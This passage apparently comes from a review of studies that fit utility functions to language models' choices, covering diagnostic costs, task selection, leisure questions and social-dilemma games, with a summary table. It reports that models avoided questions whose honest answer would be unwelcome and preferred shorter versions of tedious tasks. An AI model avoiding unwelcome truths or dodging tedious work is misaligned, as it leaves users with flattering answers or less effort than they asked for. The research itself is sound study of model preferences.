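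Yamin and colleagues' predictions about changes to the prompt are a harder test. They told a model which costs to use and calculated how much its losses should fall if it adopted those costs and kept the same beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. They also gave the model the true probability of illness. If this had changed only its beliefs, the fitted costs should again have predicted the improvement, but the correlation was −0.26. Given this probability, the models acted as though the cost of deferring had risen.

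A theory that separates credences from utilities has trouble explaining this result, since information about a probability should not change how bad a missed illness is. The theory could let utilities depend on whether the prompt contains a probability, but this finer division of outcomes would need its own test.

### Doing the chosen task

In most of these experiments, nothing happens to the model as a result of its choice. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required twenty models from ten providers to start on whichever task they picked.

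One experiment offered models two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The comparison controls for output length, so a general preference for writing less doesn't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

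In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but 20 were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. The researchers made these by letting models write whatever they liked and then working out questions that would prompt similar texts. Nearly every model ranked the leisure category first, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. According to the fitted scores, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

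A third experiment offered professional tasks from different industries. The models tended to favour technical and scientific work over real estate. Stronger models had fewer cycles here too, but this trend nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong preference for one position.

Because the model has to do the task it chooses, its choice is more than an answer to a hypothetical question. But the results aren't evidence of utility over states of the world, because all the model gets from its choice is more text to write. The preference for leisure questions could be a preference over whole texts. Models readily write the texts behind these questions when left alone, so those texts are probable, and a utility function equal to log probability would rank them highly. Wang and colleagues regard many of the preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives don't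 easily explain them, but they had no base models for comparison and so couldn't test where the preferences came from.

The leisure result still provides a kind of evidence that low cycle rates do not, because what the models wrote when they could write anything predicted their forced choices.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Bad reasoning may also keep a model from choosing what it prefers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allowed for this in three games where a model's own earnings can conflict with its partner's earnings and with the environment. Players contribute to a public good in one game, try to prevent a shared loss in another, and draw on a common resource in the third.

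The utility function weights the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the environmental result. Five other parameters describe how the model departs from maximising it: how closely its choices follow the calculated values, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random. The researchers estimated the weights and these parameters together, because a low contribution could come from selfishness or from a failure to foresee later benefits.

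They also estimated the weights from 15 questionnaires and allocation tasks, ten established and five designed for the study. Without instructions about what to value, all three models they tested (Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8) weighted their own and the partner's payoff about equally in the questionnaires. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero.

For example, suppose that contributing one token to the public good returns 0.4 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.6, and gives the partner 0.8. A player that cares only about the two payoffs and weights them equally gains 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 from each token it contributes, so it should contribute everything. A player that cares only about its own payoff should contribute nothing.

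The utilities from the questionnaires consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in the last round. Short-sightedness can't explain the error, because there were no later rounds to plan for. The models may have treated the questionnaires as moral questions and the games as contests to win. If so, the two methods measured responses to different kinds of prompt.

Weights fitted in one game, together with the five numbers for imperfect choice, had some predictive value in the other games. Predicting choices in a different game is a stricter test than predicting more answers to the same questionnaire, because the same action can have different consequences there. The estimated weights still differed between games, which they would not if the preferences were perfectly stable. When Abels and colleagues instructed models to care only about the environment, the average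 estimated weight on the environment was 0.985 in the game about preventing losses and 0.423 in the one about a common resource.

### Domains, possible refutations and predictions

The studies differ in what they assign utility to and in how far their predictions reach beyond the choices behind the fit.

| Study | Domain | What could have refuted the attribution | What it predicted beyond the fitted choices |
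|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Short descriptions of outcomes, which behave like propositions | Frequent cycles, poor predictions of new comparisons, or different utilities after translation | Answers to open questions, more than 60% of the time in the largest models |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Descriptions of rescues and policies | Wrong predictions of held-back choices; for utilities as incentives, equally good work for high and low outcomes | 94.4% of held-back choices, but not the quality of work |
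| Slama and colleagues | Entities | Advice and actions unrelated to the preferences | Donation advice and refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Sixteen abstract values | Different rankings in the dilemmas | Forced choices in dilemmas, once models could decline to rank the values; little when they could also decline in the dilemmas |
| Yamin and colleagues | Results of a diagnosis, such as a missed illness | Decisions that no fixed costs fit, given the stated probabilities | The effect of prescribing costs, but not of supplying probabilities |
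| Wang and colleagues | Tasks that the model then starts | Frequent cycles, or the same choices for tedious and creative tasks | A preference for questions that lead to what models write freely |
| Abels and colleagues | Payoffs, inequality and environmental results in games | Poor predictions in new scenarios or other games | Choices in other games; weights from questionnaires did so inconsistently |
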